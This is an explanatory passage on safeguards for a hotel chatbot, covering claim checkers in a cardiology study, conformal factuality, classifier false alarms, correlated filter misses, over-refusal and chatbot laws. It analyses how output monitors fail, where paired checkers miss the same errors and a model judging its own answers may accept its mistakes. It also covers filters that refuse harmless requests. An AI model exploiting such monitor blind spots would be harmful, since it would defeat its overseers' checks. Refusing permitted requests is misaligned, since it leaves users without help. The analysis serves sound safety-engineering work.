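*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a complete system for checking and correcting answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim with five passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the checker rejected. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search methods, for 1,920 runs in total. They audited all 606 claims rejected in the first round, and a physician confirmed the claims they classed as real errors.

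Only 284 of the checker's 606 rejections (47%) identified real errors. In 235 cases the checker was wrong. In the rest, the rejected text agreed with another source or with a different edition of the guidelines. The checker found only 36–41% of the distinct errors confirmed by the audit in a single run, and 71–80% in three runs combined.

According to the abstract, the system reduced genuine errors to 1.7% of final answers. But this figure counts only errors the checker was still rejecting at the end, not those it had accepted. When the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, the weighted error rate was 3.2%. Masimov and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 452 wrong claims (range 95 to 963) among all those accepted, or about one for every four answers. The five errors the physician found were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per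 minute instead of 170.

The rewriting itself introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still rejected in final answers. In some cases, the checker had rejected a correct claim and the model replaced it with a false one.

Deleting a doubtful claim may be safer than rewriting it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two, using three AI models as judges. All three detected more hallucinations after rewriting than after deletion, but their estimates of how much rewriting helped varied widely. The share of answers with hallucinations fell by 28.4 percentage points according to Qwen, 20.9 according to Llama and only 1.5 according to Gemma. A company that used only one judge could conclude that its repair step works very well or hardly at all, depending on the judge.

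### Prices and policies in fixed wording

The hotel can avoid the checker's errors on a few important facts by having ordinary code supply those facts instead of the model. The model's draft contains placeholders, as SimpleTOD's replies did, and the code fills in "6 p.m. on Saturday" and "£120" from the reservation system. For the refund policy, the code inserts a paragraph that the hotel's lawyers have approved.

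The cardiology audit suggests that this could prevent many errors. Of the 59 distinct errors that the physician confirmed, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and another 8 gave the wrong grade for a recommendation or its evidence. A program could look up the correct thresholds and grades in a table.

Fixed wording can still be wrong or out of date, as a template may have been in the Air Canada case. The model can also choose the wrong paragraph or add a sentence that contradicts the right one, so a checker still has to read the words around the approved text.

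### A statistical guarantee for the remaining claims

A claim checker usually gives each claim a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is high enough. Conformal factuality sets this threshold from examples so that a chosen share of answers will contain no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the method, which works like this:

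1. The developer collects n questions of the kind users ask, has the system answer them, and labels every claim as true or false.
2. The checker scores every claim.
3. For each question, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, or the lowest possible score if there are none. Deleting every claim at or below this score would leave only true ones.
4. The developer sorts the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the share of answers that may contain a false claim.

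With 99 questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. The highest false score for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the others. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the threshold, in which case the system deletes every false claim. In symbols, P(all remaining claims are true) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires no assumption about how good the checker is, but a poor checker leads to a high threshold that also removes many true claims. A stricter guarantee needs more questions, and a 99% guarantee (α = 1%) requires at least 99. With only 50, the formula sets the threshold at the 51st score, which does not exist, so the only safe choice is to delete every claim.

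The guarantee covers an average over questions, so it doesn't protect a small group such as bereaved guests, just as a limit on average harm in training doesn't. It also covers only the claims left in the reply. A reply that keeps the mention of free cancellation but drops the Saturday deadline contains no false claim, yet it could cost the guest £120. An empty reply also counts as true, and Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or useless answers.

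The proof assumes that the examples and the new questions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption in two ways. First, they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a different model. The share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Second, they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the examples brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty.

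A hotel that changes its model, its policies or its mix of guests may therefore need new examples. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also points out that failed retrieval invalidates the assumption that the evidence is adequate, and that a higher threshold alone can't compensate for an unreliable scorer. If the search program returns last year's cancellation policy, the checker may give a high score to a claim that is no longer true.

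### One million replies through one filter

The output classifier looks for harmful content, such as insults or dangerous advice, and the hotel's reply contains none. Most replies are like this, which makes even a small false-alarm rate expensive. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is unsafe, and that a filter catches 95% of unsafe replies and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. Out of a million replies:

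| | Blocked | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 950 | 50 |
| Safe replies | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks, about 9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Benchmark scores can hide this problem because benchmarks contain far more unsafe text than ordinary conversations. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open safety classifiers on 5,000 examples using F1, which combines the share of unsafe replies that a classifier catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision). Scores for final replies ranged from 34.7% for Meta's first Llama Guard to 86.1% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B. Model size did not reliably predict the score, as the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 62.9% and a YuFeng model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 81.7%.

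In this test, 45% of the replies were unsafe. If the best classifier's recall and precision are both about 86%, it wrongly flags about 11% of the safe replies. If only 1 reply in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. That figure should be higher for a hotel, because replies about breakfast are much easier to classify than the safe replies in a benchmark about extremism and hate speech, but the F1 score can't be used to work out how much higher.

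Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can also have very different false alarm rates. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developer's classifier, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, with public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. Polyglot-DC2-Guard's F1 scores were within one point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's, but on one measure of false alarms it flagged 9.8% of items, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate.

### Two filters that miss the same cases

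If a second filter also misses 5% of unsafe replies, and its misses are independent of the first filter's, only 5% of the remaining 50 get through, or 2.5 per million replies.

Now suppose that 4% of unsafe replies are of a kind that neither filter detects, perhaps because both were trained on the same data. To miss 5% overall, each filter must miss about 1% of the other unsafe replies. Almost none of those others get past both filters, but the 4% all do, so about 40 unsafe replies per million still get through. The second filter stops only 10 more. If its false alarms are independent of the first filter's, it also nearly doubles the number of blocked safe replies, from 9,990 to about 19,900.

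The cardiology study shows that two checkers can miss the same errors. Masimov and colleagues gave a second judge, GPT-5.4, the same claims and retrieved passages. It rejected 82% of the real errors that the first checker had caught. It also rejected three of the five errors in the physician's sample that the first checker had accepted, and the researchers suggest that a second checker could intercept most such errors. However, the sample deliberately included every accepted claim that GPT-5.4 disputed. After correcting for this, GPT-5.4 would reject only about a third of the missed errors, though five errors are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it may have been more likely to accept its own mistakes.

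The research system's filters also performed poorly. GPT-4o missed 45% of unsafe requests and 41% of unsafe outputs. If these misses were independent, only 18% of unsafe cases would pass both filters. But in another comparison, with GPT-4o as the filter at every stage, *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* reports that the complete system stopped only 54% of unsafe cases, so 46% got through. The filters could be missing many of the same cases, but the two tests may also have used different cases.

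Two safeguards are more likely to catch different errors if they use different information. For example, a check against the reservation system can catch errors that a language model judging tone might miss.

### Refusal and hand-over to staff

The simplest way to handle a blocked reply is to replace it with a fixed sentence that declines to help. Dinan and colleagues describe this as a two-stage design, in which a classifier detects an offensive reply and the system then sends a canned one. This design prevents the harmful reply but leaves the user without an answer.

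Stronger safeguards often refuse more harmless requests. In the research system, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the filter raised the share of unsafe cases stopped from 53.6% to 62.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 3.7% to 5.9%. These rates don't measure the consequences of a refusal. A tourist who can't get a restaurant recommendation loses very little, whereas a patient who gets no answer about a drug interaction may take both drugs. The companies and researchers who choose a filter's threshold therefore need to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how often it happens.

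Handing doubtful cases to staff avoids many of these problems. In the hotel example, the policy doesn't mention bereavement, but a manager may be able to waive the charge. The assistant can explain the deadline, then pass on the request for a refund. It should do this before Saturday evening, or cancel the room first if the guest agrees.

A system can do this only as often as staff time allows. If each of the 10,940 blocked replies above takes two minutes to review, reviewing them takes about 365 hours per million replies. Reviewers who find a real problem in only 9% of cases may also start to approve replies without reading them carefully.

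Disagreement between checkers can help staff choose which claims to review. In the cardiology study, claims that the first checker accepted and the second judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for claims that both accepted. The disputed claims made up under 4% of all accepted claims. Staff who reviewed only these would find about a third of the remaining errors, though this rests on a handful of cases.

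### How many clean tests are enough?

Before launch, the hotel might test its complete system on 1,000 questions and find no unsafe reply. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with n clean results at the 95% level is the one that makes such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean tests therefore support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000.

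| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the last claim to about 47,000. If the graders miss half of all failures, the claim requires 60,000 tests even when they report none.

The tests must also be independent of one another and resemble what real users ask. Thirty thousand rewordings of 100 questions are closer to 100 independent tests than to 30,000. Dinan and colleagues note that their own safety tests can reveal particular errors but can't prove that there are none.

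The hotel can continue testing after release by reviewing its logs, although this can't undo a false promise that a guest has already relied on. Reviewing blocked replies shows how many were blocked by mistake, but to find unsafe replies that the filter missed, someone has to read the ones that passed. With the filter above, 50 of the 989,060 replies sent are unsafe, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random ones to expect to find one. Checking complaints and disputed claims finds failures faster, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The hotel can also use recent logs as new examples for a conformal threshold after it changes its model.

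### Safeguards required by law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law on 13 October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the hotel's assistant.

AGORA's text of *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires a companion chatbot's operator to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. Most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

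From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to the Daily Journal. The count will be hard to interpret because a high number could come from many users in distress, a sensitive filter or many false alarms. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

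Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty also covers customer service, and the Act set its starting date as 2 August 2026.

Neither this disclosure duty nor the California companion-chatbot law requires a system to check its claims against documents or sets a maximum rate of false or harmful replies. The hotel's assistant could say that it is an AI system, promise the guest a refund that doesn't exist, and still meet the duty.
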